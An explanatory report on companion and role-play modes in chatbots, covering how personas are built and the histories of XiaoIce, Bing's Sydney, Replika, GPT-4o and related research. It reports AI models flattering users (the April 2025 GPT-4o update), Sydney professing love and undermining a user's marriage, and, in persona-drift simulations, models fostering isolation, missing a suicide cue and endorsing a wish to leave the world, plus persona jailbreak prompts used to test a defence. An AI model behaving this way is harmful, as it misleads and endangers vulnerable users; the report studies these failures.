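# Companion and role-play modes in general-purpose chatbots and their governance

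## What companion and role-play modes are and how they are built

In companion and role-play modes, an AI chatbot answers as a character with its own name and manner instead of as a plain assistant. People use these modes for interactive stories, company or romance. Some products offer only this, and the best known, Replika, dates from 2017. Companies have also added such features to general-purpose chatbots, and have often removed them later. xAI added animated characters to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. OpenAI announced mature content for ChatGPT in October 2025 and abandoned the plan in March 2026. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion products after a July 2026 rule, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*.

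A *general-purpose chatbot* is a conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT, that its maker offers for many kinds of task. A *dedicated companion app* is sold mainly for relationships or character chat. In Replika, for example, the user names a companion, designs its looks and chooses whether it will be a friend or a partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 such apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Character.AI, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026 with about 12 million users, according to DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？*.

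The other three terms describe features, and Grok currently has an example of each. A *companion mode* keeps up a personal relationship with the user through a lasting character, such as Grok's flirtatious anime figure Ani. In a *role-play mode*, the chatbot plays a character or acts out a story, whether or not any relationship lasts. Grok's "argumentative", "romantic" and "therapist" settings change how the chatbot talks without giving the user a persistent partner. The child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media lists these settings separately from the companions in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). An *adult mode* allows sexual text or other mature content for users the product judges to be adults, sometimes on little evidence. Grok's companions have a version marked "NSFW" (not safe for work), which, according to Grok's own account relayed by Euronews (2025), requires an explicit command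 and an age check to unlock. When Common Sense Media tested the product between November 2025 and January 2026, the website did not check users' ages and the mobile app accepted any age the user entered.

### One model, several characters

A company can build a companion mode in layers on top of the same language model that drafts emails and fixes code.

Training is the bottom layer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how it produces an assistant. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of text. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires predicting what people say and do. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. By the end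 of this phase, the model can continue a vast range of characters but has no fixed character of its own. In post-training, developers feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that helpful and accurate replies from the Assistant become more likely. The result is a default *persona*, meaning the character a model presents, including its name, manner, backstory and stated feelings. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, offer this account as a useful way of thinking and say they are unsure how complete it is.

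Developers have considerable control over that default. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models into 11 different personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones, and report that training shaped the persona more effectively than written instructions did. Developers of commercial assistants also shape their personas. Claude's training, for example, includes responding warmly, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*.

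The *system prompt* comes next. It contains the standing instructions that the product gives the model before the user's first message, and it can replace the default persona or only modify it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Assistant Axis*. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and asked three open models the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. A separate model then sorted the answers by whether the model assumed the role entirely and never mentioned being an AI, showed traits of the role but still called itself an AI, or did not play along. Roles close to ordinary office work tended to produce the mixed result. For example, a model told to be a lawyer would typically offer legal advice while describing itself as a language model.

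Lu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity across roles. The characters differed mainly in their distance from the default Assistant, with consultants and reviewers near it and bards and ghosts far away. The researchers conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Emotional conversations can pull it away even without a special prompt, an effect they call persona drift.

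*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) puts the role of the prompt into a formula. The expected strength of a persona $p$ is

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\,[\,s_p(x, y)\,]$$

At its simplest, a companion mode is a change to the system prompt that makes a chatbot's replies show a persona more strongly. Even with the same trained model and the same user message, changing only the system prompt can turn a reply that shows little of the persona into one that shows it strongly.

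The prompt can contain more than a description of the character. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, about 75 hours in total. Day had a hidden goal for each conversation and built up profiles of the participants. When the researchers later disclosed the goals, profiles and prompts, some participants felt more in control, while others felt that they had seen how Day was being controlled.

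*Memory* carries a relationship from one session to the next. Chatting does not normally change the trained model, so the product has to save something from each conversation, perhaps a summary or a list of facts, and add it to the model's input next time, alongside the system prompt. Assistants use the same method to remember a user's job or preferred programming language, but memory matters more in a companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied too much on companion chatbots, found that memory makes the companion recognisable across sessions and that, for the same reason, a memory failure hurts.

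Developers add voice, avatars and reward mechanics on top of the character's conversation. Replika gives its character a diary and a room that the user can decorate. Rauh and colleagues observe that the diary and the memory features strengthen the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed. Grok's companions have moving bodies, expressive voices and mechanics from mobile games. Common Sense Media found that users raise a relationship level by spending time talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and that unbroken "streaks" of use unlock clothing for it. It also found that the app sends notifications inviting the user back, sometimes into a sexual scene. A company could switch off all of these mechanics without changing the character's conversation.

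### An illustration: "I had a bad day"

The table below gives an invented example in which one model receives the message "I had a bad day" under two different system prompts.

| | Assistant prompt | Companion prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Be helpful and brief. Offer practical next steps. | You are Mira, the user's girlfriend. Be affectionate. Stay in character. |
| Reply | "I'm sorry to hear that. Would you like to talk it through, or is there something I can help you sort out?" | "Oh no. Come and sit with me. I've been wondering about you all afternoon. What happened?" |
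| What the product stores | Nothing, since the message holds no fact that would help with a later task | "Tuesday: bad day. Ask how it turned out." |
| Next session | An empty box that waits for a request | "You were so low on Tuesday, and I kept thinking about you. Is it any better?" |

Both replies are kind, but only the companion's claims a life shared with the user. Mira says she has been wondering all afternoon, although the system ran no computation about this user during that time. Two days later, the stored line makes the claim of a shared life more believable, because "you were so low on Tuesday" is true. The companion also speaks first, which makes an ordinary return to the app seem like the continuation of an earlier exchange.

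Real products behave in much this way. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, the reviewer left Ani for a while and came back to the line "Time moves so slowly when you're not here." Ani still had the assistant's general abilities. The reviewer found that the character would discuss anything, including whether to spend $5,000 on clown shoes, if one ignored the flirting for long enough.

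### Three routes to companion use

In the first route, the company writes the prompt, chooses the voice and puts the finished character in a menu for the user to pick.

On the second route, the user creates the companion. ChatGPT and similar products have a field for custom instructions, which work much like a system prompt. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with chatbots, mostly general-purpose ones, and several had set their companion's personality this way. One relationship had started as role-play of a television character. Interviewees also built the memory layer by hand. They kept documents about the companion and its history, in Google Docs for example, and removed outdated material, sometimes with the chatbot doing much of the organizing.

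The third route starts with ordinary help. None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed reported setting out to form a romance. Three had begun with tasks such as job applications and work advice, and four with creative tasks such as writing and role-play. Some never designed a character, and one described their companion as simply the base Claude model. Several said the relationship began when the chatbot abruptly called them "wife" or "husband", or called itself their "boyfriend". The researchers recruited through companion communities and TikTok accounts about AI companionship, so the interviews show how these relationships develop but not how common this route is.

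A chatbot's design influences the role people give it. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika to rank 16 roles that the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the top rank. Among ChatGPT users, "assistant" averaged 14.2 and "partner" 2.7. Replika users ranked "friend" highest, at 13.0, but gave "assistant" and "partner" the same score, 10.0, so people also use an app marketed for love for a fair amount of practical help. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found a similar overlap, as 46.8% of those who did not name companionship as their main use still described their relationship with the chatbot in the language of companionship.

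Removing a menu item closes only the first of these routes. The character disappears, along with its prompt, avatar and streak counter, but the trained model is unchanged and can play much the same character for anyone who types in a description. The third route never had a menu item. Lee and colleagues also describe users "porting" a companion they have built to another company's chatbot, treating it as a set of traits and behaviours that does not depend on any one platform. Their participants found model changes and new safety restrictions more disruptive than what their families or the public thought of them, but these changes rarely ended a relationship.

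Removing the first route still provides some protection. It offers a ready-made character to anyone who opens the menu, without a prompt or a long acquaintance, and it is where the avatars and reward mechanics are. To affect the other two routes, a company has to change how the model itself responds. *LLM Persona Unlearning* describes an attempt to make a chosen persona hard to bring out even when the system prompt specifies it. Applying this method to companionship would be difficult because a novelist might reasonably ask for the same devoted girlfriend character that a company wants to suppress.

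### Fiction and relationship

The novelist's case points to a distinction between fiction that the user directs and a relationship that the user treats as real. This distinction matters for everything a company or lawmaker might want to restrict. A user directing fiction stands outside the story, decides where it goes, and reads "I missed you" as a line spoken to a character. A user who treats the relationship as real takes the same line as addressed to them. If the company retires the character, that user loses a companion, whereas someone directing fiction loses a plaything or a tool.

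A transcript is a poor guide to whether someone is using a chatbot for role-play or companionship, because the words can be identical and people move between the two. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used role-play to try out pronouns, approach painful experiences indirectly and rehearse hard conversations before having them offline, all in the same system that gave them comfort and company. Such scenes are fictional in form but are about the user's own life. For some of the adults Lee and colleagues interviewed, imaginary worlds that the chatbot had proposed became lasting parts of a relationship they regarded as genuine.

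Asking users whether they believe the character is a person also fails to show whether the relationship is a game to them. A user can type "I know you're not real" and still be deeply attached. One participant in the same study had feelings for a companion and saw no contradiction in knowing that it was not human and did not love them back. Manoli and colleagues found this pattern often enough to name it "bounded personhood", meaning deep attachment together with a denial that the chatbot has real human qualities. Only 27.7% of their Replika users thought any AI was already sentient, although "friend" was the role that Replika users ranked highest.

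Better evidence that someone uses a chatbot as a companion comes mostly from outside any single conversation. It would include whether the person returns to the same character for months, keeps records of it, gives up time with friends for it, or grieves when an update changes it. A company can see from its usage logs whether a user keeps returning, but it would have to ask the user about most of the rest. Any legal definition of a companion chatbot that depends on the nature of the relationship is hard to apply for the same reason.

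## Early experiments and reversals, 2014 to 2024

### XiaoIce, built for long conversations

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou et al., 2018) states that its main goal was to be a companion with which people form long-term emotional connections. Users reached it through messaging apps such as WeChat and QQ. On WeChat, its persona was an affectionate, reliable and funny 18-year-old girl. Microsoft chose this persona after analysing the conversations of millions of people and finding that those who avoided swearing, bullying and other inappropriate talk were mostly young women. XiaoIce also had more than 230 skills, from recommending films to telling stories, so it did some of an assistant's work too.

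Developers can judge an assistant by how often it completes a task. Zhou and colleagues proposed judging a companion by *conversation-turns per session* (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one sitting. They modelled chat as a series of decisions in which the system picks a skill, then a reply, and receives a reward from the user's response. They looked for the choices that produced the highest expected CPS, averaged over one to six months. The long window matters because a chatbot can prolong a single chat with empty replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people come back for more of those. Task skills shorten the current chat, but the team kept them because they thought a useful companion would earn more trust over time.

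By this measure XiaoIce did very well. It averaged 23 turns per session and had reached 660 million users by 2018, counting everyone who had subscribed. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives the longest session in China as 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, and treats such sessions as proof of the chatbot's value in daily life. They could equally be a sign that something was wrong with the user, and a high CPS is consistent with either explanation. The relationship that Zhou and colleagues present as an example of success is ambiguous in the same way. The user starts by testing XiaoIce's features, after seven weeks is talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later prefers it whenever he needs someone to talk to.

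### Bing Chat and Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode for finding information to its search engine Bing, using OpenAI's technology. On February 16 a New York Times columnist, Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, described a session in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported that Sydney was Microsoft's old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. A user there had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that Sydney had become rude and used the insult in Mollman's title.

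Some early testers used Bing as something close to a companion, though Microsoft had not designed it as one. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* mentions two-hour chats and "social entertainment", a use the company had not fully envisioned. It also reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or lose its intended tone. Microsoft suggested that a long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes copies the user's tone. The second explanation is an early description of what Lu and colleagues later measured as persona drift. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told The New York Times that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the complaint from India had been made three months earlier.

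Microsoft responded in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* by capping conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the context and start again. Microsoft justified the cap with its own usage data, which showed that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the session limit to 6 and added a turn counter and a choice of tones from "Precise" to "Creative". Bing now declined to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

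Resetting a conversation after five exchanges, Bing's first limit, does little harm to a search engine. XiaoIce's average session was more than four times that long, and longer than the point at which Microsoft saw Bing's tone begin to worsen. A company that wants a companion mode therefore needs a model that behaves consistently over long conversations, because cutting them short would spoil the product.

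### Replika without erotic role-play

Replika, a dedicated companion app, offered basic chat for free and charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that let users choose a relationship status, such as partner or spouse, and take part in erotic role-play. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

On February 2, 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) refers to press reports of tests on the app, and in a later decision the Garante recalled its concern that Replika's answers put children and vulnerable people at risk. Luka had 20 days to meet the authority's demands or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. (It did eventually receive a fine, of €5 million, according to the European Data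 Protection Board.)

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of a companion's alteration, examines what followed. Replika strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for all users, not only those in Italy. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24 the company let people who had joined before February 1 switch back to the earlier version.

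To gauge how much users had to lose, De Freitas and colleagues first asked 101 members of Replika forums to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three and below a close family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Both groups came from enthusiast communities, so the scores describe committed users rather than everyone who downloads the app.

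The third study examined how users reacted to the removal. The researchers collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the emotion in each. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of that increase came from people posting more, since the daily total quadrupled, but the share of posts that were negative also rose by 11 percentage points. The share had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it also fell around a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts containing mental-health phrases such as "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

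To test cause and effect, the team then ran experiments in which users of various companion apps read about an imaginary update and rated how they would feel. Among 320 people, those told that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on mourning, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. Offering a way back to the old version lowered the score to 39 in the cold-companion group but raised it to 16 in the no-change group, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. In the last experiment, with 302 people, the update was an improvement. Mourning scores were 14 with no change, 21 when the companion understood language better, and 40 when it could now talk to 8,000 other users and love 600 of them. The researchers explain these results by *identity discontinuity*, the sense that the original companion has gone.

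The experiments give good evidence that people expect to grieve when a companion changes towards them, even if the software has improved. They do not show that anyone's health got worse, because participants only imagined the update. The claim that it did rests on the Reddit posts, which show real distress among people who chose to write about it. Later events fit this pattern. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, grief and suicidal feeling on Reddit rose immediately afterwards.

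The removal also hurt Luka's business, a problem Microsoft did not face with Bing. Luka had taken away something people were paying for, and only existing customers had the option to get it back.

### Snapchat's My AI and Meta's celebrities

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, put a chatbot among its users' friends. It began considering this in January 2023 and launched My AI to paying subscribers on February 27, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. All British users had it by April 19. My AI ran on OpenAI's technology and answered ordinary questions, such as where to find Mexican food. It could also take on a name and personality written by the user, and it kept summaries of past conversations as "memories". Snap scanned messages for signs that someone wanted to buy something so it could place advertisements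 in the replies.

Before the general release, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17, compared with about a quarter of Snapchat's active subscribers. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks to this age group before launch (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023). The ICO threatened to stop Snap from processing British users' data for My AI. Snap's first four risk assessments had rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high, a rating the company later said was an error. A fifth, much more detailed assessment satisfied the ICO, and My AI remained available. The ICO (2024) called the case "a warning shot for industry" when closing it.

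Snap had to improve its paperwork and safeguards, but the decision covered only data protection. The regulator did not rule on whether having a chatbot with a chosen personality in a list of friends was good for a 14-year-old.

In September 2023, Meta announced characters for its apps that used celebrities' likenesses under other names. The model Kendall Jenner, for example, appeared as "Billie". Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) relays that Meta paid top creators up to $5 million. The arrangement confused some children. Fortune (2023) spoke to a child psychiatrist whose nine-year-old daughter guessed that Jenner used the name Billie to hide her identity.

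Android Authority's *Meta AI celebrity chatbots have been exactly as popular as you'd expect* (2024) reported that Meta cancelled all 28 of its celebrity chatbots after ten months. The main problem seems to have been lack of user interest. The Information's report, quoted in Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots*, found that none had built a particularly large following. Meta then moved to AI Studio, where users make their own characters. AI Studio led to Meta's later and more troubled character products.

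### OpenAI's rule for the GPT Store

OpenAI opened its GPT Store on January 10, 2024. The store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure with their own instructions and publish for others. OpenAI's policy stated, "We also don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but "girlfriend" bots appeared anyway, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling*. OpenAI could warn builders who broke its rules or exclude them from the store (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). It also planned to pay builders according to how much people used their GPTs, as the Indian news site BOOM noted, which gave them a reason to make the kind of bot it had banned.

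OpenAI told Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, that it removed offending GPTs "as we see them". Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested how well that worked. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend" and "hacker", sent each of 782 GPTs five direct prompts, and had a language model judge the answers. Of the romantic GPTs, 98.0% broke the rule at least once. The researchers reported violations to OpenAI, which referred them to a form for reporting GPTs one at a time. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. The whole test cost $10.06, so expense does not explain the lack of enforcement.

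The test behind the 98.0% figure failed any GPT that gave a single romantic or suggestive reply when prompted, whereas OpenAI's ban covered GPTs *dedicated* to romance. Across all the subjects tested, including cheating and hacking, the plain GPT-4 model received the same verdict as the custom GPT in 93% of cases. Most of the forbidden behaviour came from the underlying model, though some romantic GPTs went further than the plain model by adopting explicit partner personas or linking to outside companion services.

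The rule no longer appears in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, or in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the version now in force.

### Pi and the cost of company

Inflection AI, a start-up co-founded by Mustafa Suleyman, launched its chatbot Pi in May 2023 as a "kind and supportive companion" that could also provide information. Solis (2024) puts its audience in early 2024 at about 1 million users a day and 6 million a month. On March 19, 2024, the company announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would focus on building custom models for businesses. Suleyman, another founder and most of the staff left for Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). The Marketing AI Institute puts the deal, which also let Microsoft use Inflection's models, at $650 million.

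Inflection made this change under financial pressure, without being forced by a scandal or regulator. It had raised more than $1.5 billion, roughly $250 for each of Pi's monthly users, and had struggled to earn money from them. Training its own large models was very expensive, and Fortune China (2024) observed that an audience of millions was not enough in a crowded and costly field. Long conversations add to the expense because every reply uses computing power, whether or not it brings in revenue. Replika covered its costs by charging for romance, and Snap could put advertisements in My AI's answers. In its announcement, Inflection mentioned no comparable income from Pi, but said that other developers had been unable to reproduce Pi's conversational style and wanted access to the model behind it, so it decided to sell them the technology.

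### What companies knew by the end of 2024

By then companies had some practical knowledge of how these products fail. Microsoft knew that a model's manner could change over a long session. Luka had learned that abruptly changing a companion could cause a crisis among its users, and that letting them return to the earlier version could calm it. It was less clear how to make these products profitable. Millions of people would talk to a friendly chatbot, but neither Pi nor Meta's celebrity chatbots had become a lasting consumer business.

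The success measures these companies published covered use and approval: turns per session, daily users and, in Bing's case, the 71% of early testers who gave its answers a thumbs-up. None of them measured whether a person was less lonely or saw friends less often after six months. Outside researchers had only begun to study such effects. One experiment had found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Other studies warned of emotional dependence, but De Freitas and colleagues point out that these studies could not separate cause from effect. People who were already struggling may have been more likely to seek out a companion.

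## Warmth as the default: GPT-4o, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's 2024 ban on romantic companions applied to chatbots that outside builders published in its store. Over the same period, ChatGPT's own default model, GPT-4o, was becoming a companion for some of its users. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it remained ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT's.

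ChatGPT had no companion mode, but it had most of the features of one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that human-sounding voices, small talk and a stable character encourage people to treat a chatbot as a social partner. GPT-4o could talk aloud, and ChatGPT's memory carried details from one conversation to the next. The model's manner came from training, and in the year after GPT-4o's launch OpenAI released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness.

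OpenAI saw signs of attachment early. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a new voice mode in May 2024 prompted the company to run its first study of ChatGPT's effects on users, with MIT. In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

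### The April 2025 update

A month later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of how this happened.

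In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write several replies to a prompt. It scores each reply on *reward signals*, such as whether the reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The weight given to each signal therefore affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people also click it for replies that please them.

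A small invented example shows how the new signal could change the outcome. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to open a board-game café, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. In the simplest scheme, the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 \cdot \text{quality} + w_2 \cdot \text{approval}$$

| | Quality | Approval | Total with weights 1 and 0 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
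|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Once approval has a weight of 0.4, training favours the flattering reply, even though nobody asked for flattery and the quality scores have not changed. OpenAI describes a similar shift. It believes the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that they generally did so.

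OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. This test had much the same weakness as the training, because both took users' approval as a sign of quality. Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, describes a sharper disagreement, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and lost the argument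 because the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, which it could do within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about personality block a launch even when metrics looked good, and to announce subtle changes as well as large ones.

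In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its accounts, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. XiaoIce's designers had made a similar choice years earlier. Measuring long-term satisfaction is less likely to reveal dependence than to reveal empty praise, because a dependent user returns every day and may be entirely satisfied.

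### Warmer models make more mistakes

OpenAI's explanation centres on approval, which suggests that a company could remove the flattery and keep the warmth by correcting the rewards. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth causes problems by itself. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters to imitate the rewritten replies, without rewarding any model for pleasing people.

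The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four topics, with differences ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken opinion to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

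| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions. Even that average is large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The effect was also strong when users were sad, which is when it could do the most damage.

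Several controls support the view that warmth caused the extra errors. The team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied on those tests would probably not notice the extra errors.

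Ibrahim and colleagues also asked three of the models for warmth in the system prompt, without further training. Accuracy again tended to fall, though by less and not in every case. This result is relevant to companion modes because many of them use such a prompt. The experiment does not establish how often ChatGPT misled people, since commercial training is more elaborate and few users may combine a sad confession with a factual question. It also does not rule out a model that is both warm and accurate. The researchers suggest rewarding both qualities, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

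### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

The warmth experiment measured single replies, but people who treat a chatbot as a companion talk to it at length. Lu and colleagues studied what happens inside a model during such conversations. This required access to the models' internal activity, so they used three open models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, instead of GPT-4o.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. For each of their 275 roles, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which the model played that role. Each average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant. The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the average of the ordinary assistant answers.

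To check that this direction affects behaviour, the team pushed the models' activations along it while they were answering. When prompted to act as an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made some models write mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the question.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns on four kinds of subject. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them well away from it. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. At least in these models, the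 type of message seems to matter more than the number of messages before it. Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations would have been a blunt remedy for this drift, because a single painful confession can have an effect in the first few turns.

Some of the simulated conversations ended badly. In one, a user was afraid to tell anybody about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and never to ask for a change, and it missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama first described itself as a tool for assistance, then claimed a special bond with the user, and finally endorsed a wish to leave the world behind.

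Drift from the assistant role does not always cause harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives many more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52), and models close to the assistant very rarely gave any.

Lu and colleagues therefore tried to limit the movement, using a method they call *activation capping*:

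$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, and $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far $h$ lies towards the assistant end. If this value is below the threshold $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$; otherwise, it leaves $h$ unchanged. For example, if $v$ has length one, the threshold is 5 and the value is 2, the formula adds $3v$.

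The team tested the cap on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 adversarial prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. The evidence that the cap also limits drift in emotional conversations consists of a few replayed examples. In the conversation about trauma, the capped model still gave comfort but suggested turning to other people too.

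The method might let a company offer role-play without giving up the assistant's judgement. In one example, a user told Qwen to be a broker who arranges insider trading. The capped model accepted the part but refused the illegal requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. The researchers did not measure how well a capped model plays characters, but they set the threshold near the assistant's usual position. A ghost or a bard normally falls far below that, so a constant cap would probably make such characters sound more like consultants. A company could instead apply the cap only when a user seems distressed, but it would need a reliable way to recognise distress in a story. Lu and colleagues also describe putting the cap into a real product as an open challenge.

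People in relationships with chatbots noticed the research. In *Coherence, Not Conformity*, the bloggers at houseofsolance (2026) recall that the paper's title alone sounded like a plan to flatten everything they had built, but they became more hopeful after spending two days with the paper.

### Removal and return in August 2025

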